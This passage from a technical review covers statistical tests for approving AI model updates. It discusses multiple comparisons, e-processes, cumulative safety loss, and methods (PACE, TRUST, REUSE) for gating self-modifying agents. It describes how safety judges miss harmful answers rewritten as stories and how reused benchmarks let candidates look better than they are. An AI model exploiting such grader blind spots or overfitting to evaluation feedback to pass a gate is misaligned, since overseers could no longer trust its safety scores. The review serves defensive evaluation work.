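A clustered standard error is reliable only when there are many groups. The last row of the table depends on four requests, so the normal approximation is again doubtful. In simulations with few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered normal intervals also had too little coverage, and that only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. The test favoured that model because they had used it to generate the data.

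A cruder method remains valid with few groups. The evaluator counts the requests with at least one new failure, treats each request as a single item and computes the exact bound. If the groups are the same size, the rate of new failures across prompts can't exceed the share of requests that have any. If 300 prompts are made from 60 requests and none gives a discordant result, the bound is 4.9 points, compared with 1 point if each prompt is counted as a separate item. The evaluator could lower the 4.9-point bound by writing more requests, but not by writing more paraphrases.

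The right way to group items depends on what the result should apply to. If evaluators wrap 300 requests in the same six jailbreaks and want a conclusion about jailbreaks in general, they have six groups, one for each jailbreak.

### Choosing a method

| Data | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail, independent items, about 100 or more discordant | Normal formula |
| Pass/fail, independent items, fewer discordant | Score interval, or the hybrid if both models fail rarely |
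| No discordant items | Exact bound on new failures (rule of three) |
| Very serious failures, where the 5% must hold without approximation | Exact bound, on new failures alone or with repairs |
| Graded scores, large sample, no extreme rare differences | Normal formula on the paired differences |
| Graded scores, where the 5% must hold without approximation | Empirical Bernstein if the models rarely differ, otherwise Hoeffding |
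| Related items, many groups with discordant results | Normal formula with clustered standard error |
| Related items, few such groups | Exact bound on groups, or a Bayesian model of the groups |

The cut-off of 100 is a judgement based on the 6% error rate calculated above. The number of discordant items is unknown before the test, so the developer can fix a rule for choosing the method in advance instead of fixing a single method. One such rule is to use the score interval for all independent pass/fail results unless there are no discordant items. The score interval and the normal formula nearly agree when there are many discordant items, so using the score interval there too barely changes the bound.

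## What do several slices, several candidates and repeated looks do to the bound?

The 5% error rate of a valid bound applies to one candidate, tested on one set of items, with the result read once. Release decisions often don't meet these conditions. The developer may require the candidate to pass in 32 languages, may have 20 candidates to choose from, and may watch the results come in and stop when they look good enough. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, a common correction for multiple testing, works for candidates but is needlessly strict for slices such as languages. For repeated looks, it is impossible unless someone has set the number of looks in advance.

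### Several slices

If the developer will release a candidate only when its upper bound is below the tolerance on every slice, they can test each slice at the full 5%, however many slices there are.

If a candidate is unacceptable, its true degradation exceeds the tolerance on at least one slice, say Hebrew. To be released, it has to pass on every slice. A valid test passes it on Hebrew at most 5% of the time, so it can pass on every slice at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the slices are related, and nobody needs to know which slice exceeds the tolerance. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to model updates.

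The usual correction is meant for the opposite situation, in which one success among many is enough. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a rule at Spotify that covers both situations. Spotify ships a change if at least one "success" metric improves significantly and every "guardrail" metric passes a non-inferiority test. It divides the error level among the success metrics but not the guardrails, because each added success metric gives the change another chance to ship, while an added guardrail can only block it.

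Requiring a change to pass more checks also blocks more good changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a candidate that was truly 0.01 better than the baseline on every slice, with a tolerance of 0.02. The table shows how often it passed with 512 observations per slice.

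| Slices | Each slice tested at 5% | 5% divided by the number of slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% |
| 32 | 24% | 0% |

Dividing the error level made the test useless with 32 slices, and the developer would have gained little from it. In the matching simulation of a harmful candidate, the false release rate was 2.6% without the division, already below the 5% the developer was willing to accept. Dividing the error level lowered the rate to 0.05%.

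The slices in the table were independent. The good candidate passed on all 32 slices in 96% of trials when they shared all their underlying random draws, and in 63% when they shared half. Real slices probably fall between fully independent and fully shared, for example if they are translations of the same prompts.

The remedy is to test more items on each slice. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted chance of missing a good change, not the permitted chance of shipping a bad one. A good candidate needs a 98% chance of passing on each of ten slices to have an 80% chance of passing on all of them. By the planning formula for paired tests, that takes about 2.2 times as many items per slice as an 80% chance on each would, or about 2.8 times as many with 32 slices. A developer should therefore give a slice its own test only if a failure there would be a reason to keep the baseline.

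The argument covers only the decision to release. If the developer also publishes the 32 upper bounds and claims that all of them hold, the probability that at least one is too low can be as high as 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, with independent slices. To claim with 95% confidence that all 32 hold, the developer has to compute each bound at an error level of 5%/32, or about 0.16%.

The same applies to a developer who releases the candidate only in the languages where it passed. If the candidate is unacceptable in all ten languages, it has up to a 40% chance of passing in at least one. Balachandran's audit of model updates gives a separate verdict on each slice, so it divides the error level by the number of slices.

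### Several candidates

When only one candidate has to pass for a release, each additional candidate is another chance to release an unacceptable one. If N unacceptable candidates each have a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 candidates and over 99% for 100. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general form of this formula.

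The bound for the chosen candidate is also misleading. Suppose 20 candidates are equally safe and the developer picks the one with the lowest observed degradation. The lowest of 20 independent estimates is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the true degradation. The upper bound is only 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, so it will usually be below the chosen candidate's true degradation.

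Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer testing 100 candidates on 2,048 observations each. Every candidate had a true loss of 0.0205, above the tolerance of 0.02, so none should have been released. When the developer tested each candidate at the 5% level and released any that passed, at least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

The 97.5% applies to an extreme case, in which the candidates are only just outside the tolerance and their results are independent. Checkpoints from one training run usually aren't independent, because they tend to fail on the same prompts. Candidates further outside the tolerance also pass less often. On a test like the 1,000-prompt example, with a tolerance of 1.2 points and a standard error of 0.4, a candidate that is truly 1.6 points worse than the baseline passes about 0.4% of the time. But with 100 such candidates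 and independent results, at least one would pass about a third of the time.

The simplest of the three standard remedies is to choose the candidate on separate data. The developer compares as many candidates as it likes on one set of prompts, picks one, and tests only that one on fresh prompts. How the developer searches doesn't affect the 5%. If the chosen candidate fails, the developer keeps the baseline, because testing the runner-up on the same fresh prompts would bring back the original problem.

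A developer who tests several candidates on the same prompts can divide the error level among the candidates. The table uses the normal formula to show the effect on the 1,000-prompt example.

| Candidates tested | Error level for each | Upper bound (points) | Items needed, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.18 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1% | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.52 | 2.2 |
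| 100 | 0.05% | 1.72 | 2.8 |

The example's candidate would still have passed as one of two, but not as one of five. The number of items needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, though, so testing 100 candidates takes less than three times as many items as testing one. The developer can also give more of the 5% to the most promising candidates, as long as it does so before seeing the test results.

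The remaining remedy is to test in a fixed order. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to choose settings for a trained model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. For model updates, the developer lists the candidates in order before seeing any test results, tests each in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The developer can then release any candidate that passed.

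This works because a false release requires the first unacceptable candidate on the list to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. If that candidate fails, testing stops before the developer reaches any other unacceptable one. If it passes, the developer may already be making a mistake, and further mistakes don't add to the 5%.

A fixed order suits candidates that get steadily riskier. For example, a developer might blend the old and new weights, starting with 10% of the new weights, then 20%, and so on. If the first four blends pass and the fifth fails, the developer can release any of the four but can't try the sixth. With a bad order, the first candidate might fail, and the developer would have to keep the baseline even if all the others were fine. When there is no natural order, Angelopoulos and colleagues use separate data to find one.

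In their experiments, testing in the fixed order was much more powerful than dividing the error level equally. With either method, the 5% limit covers the whole set of candidates that pass, so the developer can choose any of them, such as the most accurate, even after looking at the same test data again.

Another approach is to compute bounds that hold for all candidates at once. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to decide how many answers a system should generate before returning the highest-scoring one. Its rule chooses the number with the highest lower bound on improvement, and keeps the original system if no lower bound is above zero. The guarantee is approximate and requires a large sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried a version without this approximation and found that it performed poorly, which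 they expected because it solves a harder problem than the choice requires.

With several slices and several candidates, the developer divides the error level only by the number of candidates. For an error level of 5%, five candidates and 32 slices, each candidate has to pass every slice at 1%, not at 5%/160.

### Repeated looks

Suppose evaluators plan to run 1,000 prompts but compute the bound after every 100, and release the candidate as soon as the bound falls below the tolerance. At any single look, an ordinary 95% bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low. But because testing continues after an unlucky result, the candidate gets up to ten chances to pass. If its true degradation equals the tolerance and the estimates are normally distributed, the chance of release rises from 5% with one look to about 8% with two, 13% with five and 17% with ten. It approaches 100% as the number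 of looks grows without limit.

In the example, the problem would be even worse. If 1.6% of prompts are discordant, about a fifth of tests will have no discordant prompts among the first 100. The normal formula then gives an upper bound of zero, and the developer releases the candidate at the first look.

Repeated looks can raise the error rate even when the bounds are exact. Suppose a developer with a tolerance of 0.1 points extends a 3,000-prompt test to 4,700 prompts after one new failure. Each test has an error rate of about 5% on its own, but with both, the developer would release a candidate with a true new-failure rate of 0.1% and no repairs nearly 8% of the time.

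A developer who knows when the looks will happen can split the 5% among them in advance, as many clinical trials do. A developer who wants to look at any time needs an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the candidate is unacceptable, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares an e-process to the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

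The developer releases the candidate when the e-process reaches 20. If an unacceptable candidate reached 20 in more than 5% of repetitions, the average value at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, but the definition of an e-process limits that average to at most 1. Ville's inequality is the general result that, for an unacceptable candidate, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

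The betting formula in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) can be adapted to a tolerance. Let d be 1 if only the candidate fails on a prompt, −1 if only the baseline fails, and 0 if they agree. After each prompt, the evaluator multiplies the current value by

1 + λ(tolerance − d),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the result. If the true degradation is at or above the tolerance, then tolerance − d averages zero or less, so on average the value can't grow. With a tolerance of 1.2 points (0.012) and λ = 0.5, the multipliers are:

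| Result on the prompt | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Both models fail or neither does | 1.006 |
| Only the baseline fails | 1.506 |
| Only the candidate fails | 0.506 |

After the example's 1,000 prompts, with 10 new failures and 6 repaired ones, the value is

1.006⁹⁸⁴ × 1.506⁶ × 0.506¹⁰ ≈ 4.6.

This is well short of 20, although the same data passed the fixed-size test. If failures continued at the same rates, the value would reach 20 after about 1,960 prompts, whereas the normal bound would fall below the tolerance after about 680. So a test that allows stopping at any time can need many more prompts. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* also notes that a method designed for a fixed schedule of looks can be more powerful.

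A confidence sequence uses the same idea to produce intervals. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible value of the degradation and excludes each value whose bet reaches the threshold. The remaining values form an interval that the developer can check after every prompt.

Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't automatically solve the problem of repeated looks. According to the same paper, a rule such as "stop when the probability of benefit exceeds 95%" controls the error rate under arbitrary stopping only if researchers calibrate it by simulation for each design.

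### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses an e-process to decide which changes to keep in an AI agent that repeatedly modifies itself. Such agents typically keep any change that raises their score on a small set of test problems. ZayxShawn calls this rule greedy acceptance and argues that an agent applying it hundreds of times to the same problems will keep many changes that only looked good by chance.

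The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters as agents solving grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, another language model proposed an edit to the agent's instructions, and the agent tried the old and new instructions on the same problems, from a set of 40 reused in every round. PACE ignores problems that both versions get right or both get wrong. It multiplies its running value by 0.5 when only the old version is right and by 1.5 when only the new one is. It accepts the edit if the value reaches 20, which takes at least eight problems that only the new version gets right. After each decision, ZayxShawn checked the edit on 120 other problems and counted an acceptance as false if the edit didn't raise accuracy on them.

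In one set of experiments, the agent began with a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be an improvement. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is within the variation between runs, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. PACE's clearer advantage was consistency, since greedy acceptance sometimes kept an edit that caused a large drop in accuracy. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

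In the other set, there was no planted improvement, and the agent answered with some randomness, as most deployed models do. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points, while the largest model's didn't change. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run with every model, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started.

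These results are good evidence against greedy acceptance but weaker evidence for e-processes. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems matched PACE in the first set of experiments and also accepted fewer than one edit per run in the second. ZayxShawn says that the fixed-size test does worse with other error levels and numbers of problems, but the table for those settings covers only PACE and greedy acceptance. PACE can also miss small gains. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the edits it accepted were false.

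*PACE* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it measures accuracy, not safety. Its test checks whether the new version is better at all, which amounts to a tolerance of zero. A developer who only wants to rule out an unacceptable loss would need a test with a nonzero tolerance, like the one above.

PACE solves the problem of repeated looks but not of several candidates. Its 5% limit applies to each proposed edit separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless edits could accept up to five on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover the influence of earlier results on the 40 problems on later edits, and the same difficulty arises when a developer reuses a benchmark across releases. ZayxShawn tried a method that limits false acceptances across the whole run, but with a stricter error level it missed the planted improvement.

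### What the caution costs

In Balachandran's main set of replayed updates, the 95% confidence sequence excluded the true degradation at some point in only one of 4,290 replays, a rate of 0.0002 against a permitted 0.05. An error rate this far below the limit means the intervals were wider than necessary.

Balachandran attributes this to the mathematics, which has to protect against errors at every future time, even though any real test ends. The choice of updates probably contributed too, since in many of them the two models almost never disagreed. In the replays with fine-tuned language models, which disagreed more, the sequence failed in 2 of 80 cases (2.5%) with the smaller models and 1 of 60 (1.7%) with the larger ones. These rates are much closer to the limit, though they rest on only three failures.

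The extra width means more labelling. In a separate comparison on harmless updates where the models disagreed on at most 1% of items, an auditor who labelled every item needed a median of 1,476 labels to reach a verdict with a tolerance of 1 point. If there are no discordant items, an exact fixed-size test at the matching 97.5% level needs about 370. (Balachandran's own method needed a median of zero, because it could approve most of these updates from the disagreement rate alone.)

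A developer needs even stronger evidence when making many comparisons while also wanting to stop at any time. With five candidates, for example, each e-process has to reach 100 instead of 20. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* used e-processes to compare ways of generating answers from language models under time limits. The highest value in any comparison was 3.675, and correcting for all the comparisons would have raised the threshold from 20 to 1,440. But a less cautious statistical method would not have helped much, because that highest value came from only three discordant prompts out of 120. Even if all three favoured the same way of generating answers, two equally good ways would produce that result by chance one time in four.

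## What happens when one update follows another?

If a developer lets each release be 0.5 percentage points less safe than its predecessor, the tenth release can be 5 points less safe than the original model, even if every test worked correctly. For example, if the original failed on 2% of harmful prompts, the tenth release could fail on 7%.

Small tests make this worst case unlikely, because a candidate whose true degradation equals the tolerance passes only about 5% of the time. Larger tests are better at blocking losses above the tolerance, but they also pass smaller losses more reliably, so the total loss can come closer to the worst case. Suppose every candidate is truly 0.4 points worse than its predecessor. Each passes about 13% of the time if the standard error is 0.2 points, and about 64% of the time if it is 0.05 points. A developer whose candidate fails can build another one, so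 in the second case about 16 attempts would be enough for ten releases and a total loss of 4 points.

Clinical researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when they test each new drug against the last one approved, which may itself have been slightly worse than the one before. Feng and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in medical software. According to Balachandran, they treated approvals of successive changes to a deployed system as a series of hypothesis tests on labelled data, and limited the errors across the whole series. Developers can update software far more often than companies can release new drugs, so they have less time to notice a small loss before the next update.

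### Keeping a reference

The simplest remedy is to keep the original model as a fixed reference and test every candidate against it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for agents that change their own prompts, tools or memory. A candidate must beat the current version on at least one declared objective and stay within a tolerance of the reference on every protected capability. If the tolerance is 0.5 points and the bounds hold, the hundredth release can be no more than 0.5 points worse than the original on any protected capability.

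With a fixed reference, the first update can use nearly all of the tolerance and leave little for later ones. The test also takes more work as the updated models disagree with the reference on more prompts.

Comparing each candidate only with a fixed reference can also miss a sudden drop. If earlier updates have made the model 2 points safer than the original, a candidate can lose 2.4 points against the current model and still be within 0.5 points of the original. A developer can prevent this by testing each candidate against both the current model and the original. As with slices, each test can use the full 5% error level.

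Another remedy is to limit the total loss across all releases, for example to 1.2 points a year. If ten releases share that limit equally, each gets a tolerance of 0.12 points, which takes about 17 times as many prompts to test as a tolerance of 0.5. The developer could instead add up the releases' upper bounds, letting negative bounds offset positive ones, and compare the sum with the limit. But every bound includes its own allowance for chance. If ten updates have the same standard error and change the answers to different prompts, the sum of their bounds exceeds the sum of their observed losses by about 16 times that standard error. When the tenth release is compared directly with the original, the bound exceeds the observed loss by only about 5 times. Adding up bounds therefore makes sense mainly when the developer can no longer run the original.

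### Changing the reference

A reference may become unavailable, for example because a provider withdraws the model. Lonkar lets the developer replace it, but only after a bridge test, which explicitly compares the old reference with the new one.

Let D(X, Y) be the true failure rate of model X minus that of model Y. The original reference is R₀, and the developer later replaces it with R₁, then R₂, and so on up to R_K. Each replacement R_k must pass a bridge test against the reference before it, with tolerance ρ_k. The developer tests a candidate A against the latest reference, with tolerance ε. Its total degradation since the original is

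D(A, R₀) = D(A, R_K) + D(R_K, R_K₋₁) + … + D(R₁, R₀).

This holds because the failure rate of every intermediate reference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all the confidence bounds hold, the first term is at most ε and each of the others is at most the tolerance of its bridge test. So

D(A, R₀) ≤ ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K.

(Lonkar states the result for scores where higher is better, which reverses the signs.)

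This bound depends on how many times the reference changed, not on the number of releases. With a candidate tolerance of 0.5 points and three bridge tests at 0.2 points each, no release can be more than 1.1 points worse than the original. But if every release becomes the reference for the next one, with a bridge tolerance of 0.5 points, the tenth release can again be 5 points worse (0.5 + 9 × 0.5).

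The losses add up in this way only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same population of prompts. A developer who switches to harder prompts and a new reference at the same time can't add the losses from before the switch to those from after it.

All the bounds also have to hold at once, so Lonkar divides a single error budget among all the candidate and bridge tests. The share for the j-th test is proportional to 1/j², so the shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates follow. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. The count doesn't restart after a rejection or a change of reference.

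Lonkar, an independent researcher, tested no real agent. The paper's experiment uses simulated scores to study how a biased evaluator and sample size affect the results, and it does not test a change of reference. The cumulative bound is simple addition, so it needs no experiment to be correct, but nobody has shown in practice how many useful updates would pass such a procedure.

### The Safin-1.5 gate

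The developers of one language model have used a fixed reference for part of their release rule. *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a training loop that attacks the current model in each round and trains candidates on the attacks that succeeded. The loop then promotes the candidate with the largest safety gain among those that meet three conditions:

- Attacks succeed less often against the candidate than against the current model.
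- The candidate complies with harmless requests about as often as the initial model, within a tolerance.
- It follows instructions about as well as the initial model, within the same tolerance.

The team tied the last two conditions to the initial model to stop small losses from accumulating over the rounds. This protects the model's helpfulness from bio-creep, but it protects safety less well. Once the current model resists most attacks from the original pool of requests, the loop measures safety gains on harder attacks instead. A candidate's attack success rate on the original pool may then exceed the current model's by up to a further tolerance. These small losses could build up over several rounds, until attacks on the original pool succeeded often enough for the loop to measure gains there again. A limit tied to the initial model's attack success rate would cap the total loss.

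All of these conditions compare measured rates, and the gate is defined without a confidence bound, so it is a point-estimate rule. A candidate meets the safety condition if it resists one more attack than the current model, and choosing the largest gain among many candidates on the same validation set favours candidates that scored well by luck. The reported improvements over the previous model, Safin-1, are far larger than one attack. Attack success rates fell from 82% to 14% on the H-CoT benchmark and from about 65% to 32% on X-Teaming. A bound would matter more for the helpfulness conditions, where a candidate could pass with a measured loss just inside the tolerance when its true loss is outside it.

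### False releases accumulate too

If each decision has its own 5% error level, a developer who tests many unacceptable candidates over several years is as likely to release at least one of them as a developer who tests them all at once.

A developer can try, as Lonkar does, to limit the probability of releasing any unacceptable update in the whole series (the family-wise error rate). Balachandran's audit of model updates can also share one error budget across an unlimited series of updates. Alternatively, the developer can limit the expected share of unacceptable updates among those it accepts (the false discovery rate). If two of 40 accepted updates are unacceptable, the unacceptable share is only 5%, but the developer has still released two unacceptable updates.

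Limiting the share lets more updates through, which suits frequent changes that are easy to reverse. But a developer can dilute a harmful update with harmless ones, since accepting 19 trivial changes and one dangerous one also gives a share of 5%. And if every candidate is unacceptable, the share is 100% whenever the developer accepts anything, so a limit of 30% on the expected share permits a 30% chance of a false release. For serious harms, limiting the chance of any false release makes more sense, because good updates don't help the people harmed by a bad one.

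Tolerated losses can add up under either limit. An update that loses 0.4 points under a tolerance of 0.5 is not a false release by either standard, but ten such updates lose 4 points in total.

### How TRUST limits the false share

Testing every candidate at a 5% error level doesn't limit the share of releases that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a method called TRUST that limits the expected share by changing the error level from round to round. The paper applies TRUST to agents that repeatedly edit their own instructions, memory and workflow while the underlying language model stays the same.

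In each round, TRUST tests the null hypothesis that the candidate's true score is at least 10 points below the current agent's. It accepts the candidate only if it rejects this hypothesis, which makes this a non-inferiority test with a very large tolerance. Like PACE, TRUST measures the evidence with an e-process, so it can stop early.

The error budget is 30% over 30 rounds. By default, TRUST spends 1% of it in each round, and the error level for that round is

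error level = amount spent × (number of updates accepted so far + 1).

The first candidate is tested at an error level of 1%. After four acceptances, the level is 5%. This rule limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. If the agent has already accepted four updates, a bad fifth update can make up at most one fifth of all accepted updates. Its chance of acceptance is at most 5%, so it adds at most 5% × 1/5 = 1% to the expected share, which is the amount allocated to that round. The allocations over all rounds total at most 30%, so the expected share is also at most 30%.

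A language model can allocate more of the budget to candidates that look promising. It has to do so before the test, so a poor allocation can waste the budget but can't exceed the limit.

Reused test items are the harder problem. Each round draws 40 items from the same pool of 200, so after ten rounds the agent has received feedback on about 89% of the pool. Later candidates may do well partly because they were shaped by earlier results on the same items. TRUST therefore makes its test stricter in proportion to the chance that the next item is reused. When every item has been used before, it tests whether the candidate is less than 8 points worse than the current agent, instead of less than 10.

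The guarantee depends on the assumption that this 2-point allowance is large enough. On reused items, an unacceptable candidate must still score at least 8 points below the current agent on average. If feedback raises the candidate's score by more than the allowance, the expected share of bad updates can exceed 30%. Gao and colleagues chose the allowance themselves and acknowledge that they cannot determine the right value from the data. In one of their settings, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement was 23% with no allowance, 10% with 2 points and zero with 6 points.

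The TRUST experiments used two sets of reading questions, HotpotQA and DROP, and the programming problems in APPS. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash, which gave six settings with five runs each. The table shows averages over the six settings. SGM is an earlier method that limits the chance of any false acceptance, and the version used here is based on Hoeffding's inequality.

| Rule | Accepted updates with no improvement | Final gain (points) | Largest drop along the way (points) |
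|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| SGM | 0% | 2.8 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% is large, and all of TRUST's failures came from two of its 30 runs. These percentages count every accepted update that lowered the score on 300 separate test items or left it unchanged. TRUST's guarantee covers only updates that lose 10 points or more, so the experiment applies a stricter standard than the guarantee does. PACE did slightly better on this measure, though its final gain was smaller.

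The comparison with SGM favours TRUST less than it seems to. SGM accepted only three updates in all, even when allowed a 50% chance of a false acceptance, but it required proof of an improvement, while TRUST required only proof that the loss was below 10 points. SGM also relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which with 40 items requires an observed gain of about 32 points in the first round. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of limiting the false share from that of an easier hypothesis and a more efficient test.

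The starting agents also contained deliberate weaknesses, so large improvements were available. With weaker candidates, losses could accumulate because TRUST compares each candidate with the current agent. Five accepted updates could lose 9 points each, 45 in total, without any of them counting as unacceptable. Gao and colleagues' bound on the total decline includes these tolerated losses. A developer who wanted to use TRUST for safety would need a far smaller tolerance and a fixed reference.

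### How REUSE handles a reused benchmark

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, avoid having to assume how much reusing an evaluation makes a candidate look better than it is. Their method, REUSE, hides the evaluation results from the system that proposes changes, which learns only which candidate, if any, the developer promoted.

With one candidate per round, three rounds of yes-or-no decisions can produce only eight histories. If the proposing system has learned nothing else from the evaluation items, they can affect its next candidate only through the history that occurred. In principle, someone could have written down the candidate for each history before drawing the items. REUSE can therefore treat reuse like any other case of several candidates tested on the same prompts, and divide the error level among all the candidates that could have arisen.

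For K candidates per round, the error level for each comparison in round t, after p promotions, is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the overall limit and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions in the earlier rounds. With an overall limit of 5% and eight candidates per round, the level is about 0.16% in the first round. In round 50, after three promotions, it is about one in 77 trillion. That sounds impossible to meet, but the evidence required grows only with the logarithm. If every discordant item favours the candidate, 10 are enough in the first round and 47 in round 50. (REUSE needs slightly more, because it reserves part of the error level for a lower bound on the total improvement.)

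The probability that every promotion in the series is a true improvement is then at least 95%. If they all are, losses can't accumulate on the score that REUSE tests, since no promoted version is worse than its predecessor. The same counting would work for a test with a positive tolerance, but small losses could then add up.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one task, classifying forest land from tabular data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The researchers checked each promotion on 50,000 separate examples and counted it as false if the score did not rise. The table shows the results over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items.

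| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best observed gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide 5% equally among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Under the worst of the rules without a statistical test, 20.7% of promotions were false. REUSE made no false promotions and gained about as much as the best rule. But dividing the error level equally also produced no false promotions, even though it doesn't correct for reuse, so the experiment doesn't show that this correction was necessary. REUSE probably gained more than equal division because it uses much of its error budget early, when large improvements are still available. Its first-round error level is 50 times as high. With 10,000 items, the difference nearly disappeared, at 7.19 points against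 6.90.

TRUST lets the proposing system learn from detailed results, but its guarantee depends on an allowance that nobody can verify. REUSE depends on secrecy, which a developer can enforce by restricting access, but nobody working on the candidates may look at the prompts the model failed. Safety teams usually want to study those failures, so they would need a separate set of prompts for that. Lonkar's procedure avoids both problems by drawing fresh items for every candidate. It is probably the better choice for a developer with a few releases a year, while REUSE is more attractive when updates are frequent and specialists have to write every prompt.

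## What can go wrong even when the bound is computed correctly?

A confidence bound allows for chance in the choice of test prompts and, if the models answer with some randomness, for chance in the answers. It allows for almost nothing else. What evaluators observe is

observed degradation = true degradation + chance + bias,

where bias is any error that would remain after an unlimited number of prompts. A larger test shrinks the chance and leaves the bias as it was, so a biased test with 100,000 prompts gives a narrow interval around the wrong number.

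### A grader that treats the two models differently

Most evaluators use a judge model to decide which answers are unsafe, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. If the judge errs at the same rates on both models, the distortion in the measured safety loss is limited. With a judge that misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the measured loss is 85% of the true loss, so a loss of 1 point is measured as 0.85.

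The problem is worse when the judge's error rates differ between the two models, and an update can cause this just by changing how the model refuses. For example, the baseline might refuse at length, explaining why the request is dangerous, and the judge misclassifies some of these refusals as harmful answers. The candidate refuses in one sentence, which the judge classifies correctly.

| Per 1,000 prompts | Baseline | Candidate |
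|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, all of which the judge catches | 20 | 30 |
| Safe answers that the judge marks as unsafe | 10 | 0 |
| Total marked as unsafe | 30 | 30 |

The candidate is actually 1 point worse than the baseline, but the observed degradation is zero. If the tolerance is 0.5 points, the developer should keep the baseline. But with 10,000 prompts and the same rates, the upper bound would be at most 0.40 points, so the candidate would pass.

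A judge can mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a human check of 500 of its judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 3 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless content, such as advice on prevention. The paper infers that its measured improvement is, if anything, too small. That is plausible for a method that produces more refusals, but for an update that shortens refusals, the measured improvement could be too large.

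The style of harmful answers matters too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. Human labels barely changed, but the judges' verdicts did. The judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. For another judge, WildGuard, the figure rose from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard did slightly better on the stories. These percentages rest on only 50 harmful answers each, but a gap of 24 points is large enough to reverse a comparison. At the HarmBench judge's miss rates, a baseline that fails on 4% of prompts would appear to fail on 3.5%. A candidate that fails on 5%, always in the form of a story, would appear to fail on 3.2%. (This ignores false alarms.)

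A judge's errors also depend on the kind of harm and the safety criteria. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A developer with an unusual policy therefore can't assume that a judge will apply it just because it is in the instructions.

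### Calibrating the grader on each candidate

Lonkar proposes measuring the grader's bias separately for every candidate, because each update may change the style that the grader reacts to. Once the candidate is final, the developer draws a fresh set of calibration prompts. Both the grader and a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people who don't know which model wrote what, judge both models' answers. The average gap between the two measured degradations shows how far the grader understates the loss. Then

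upper bound on true degradation = upper bound on measured degradation + upper bound on the understatement,

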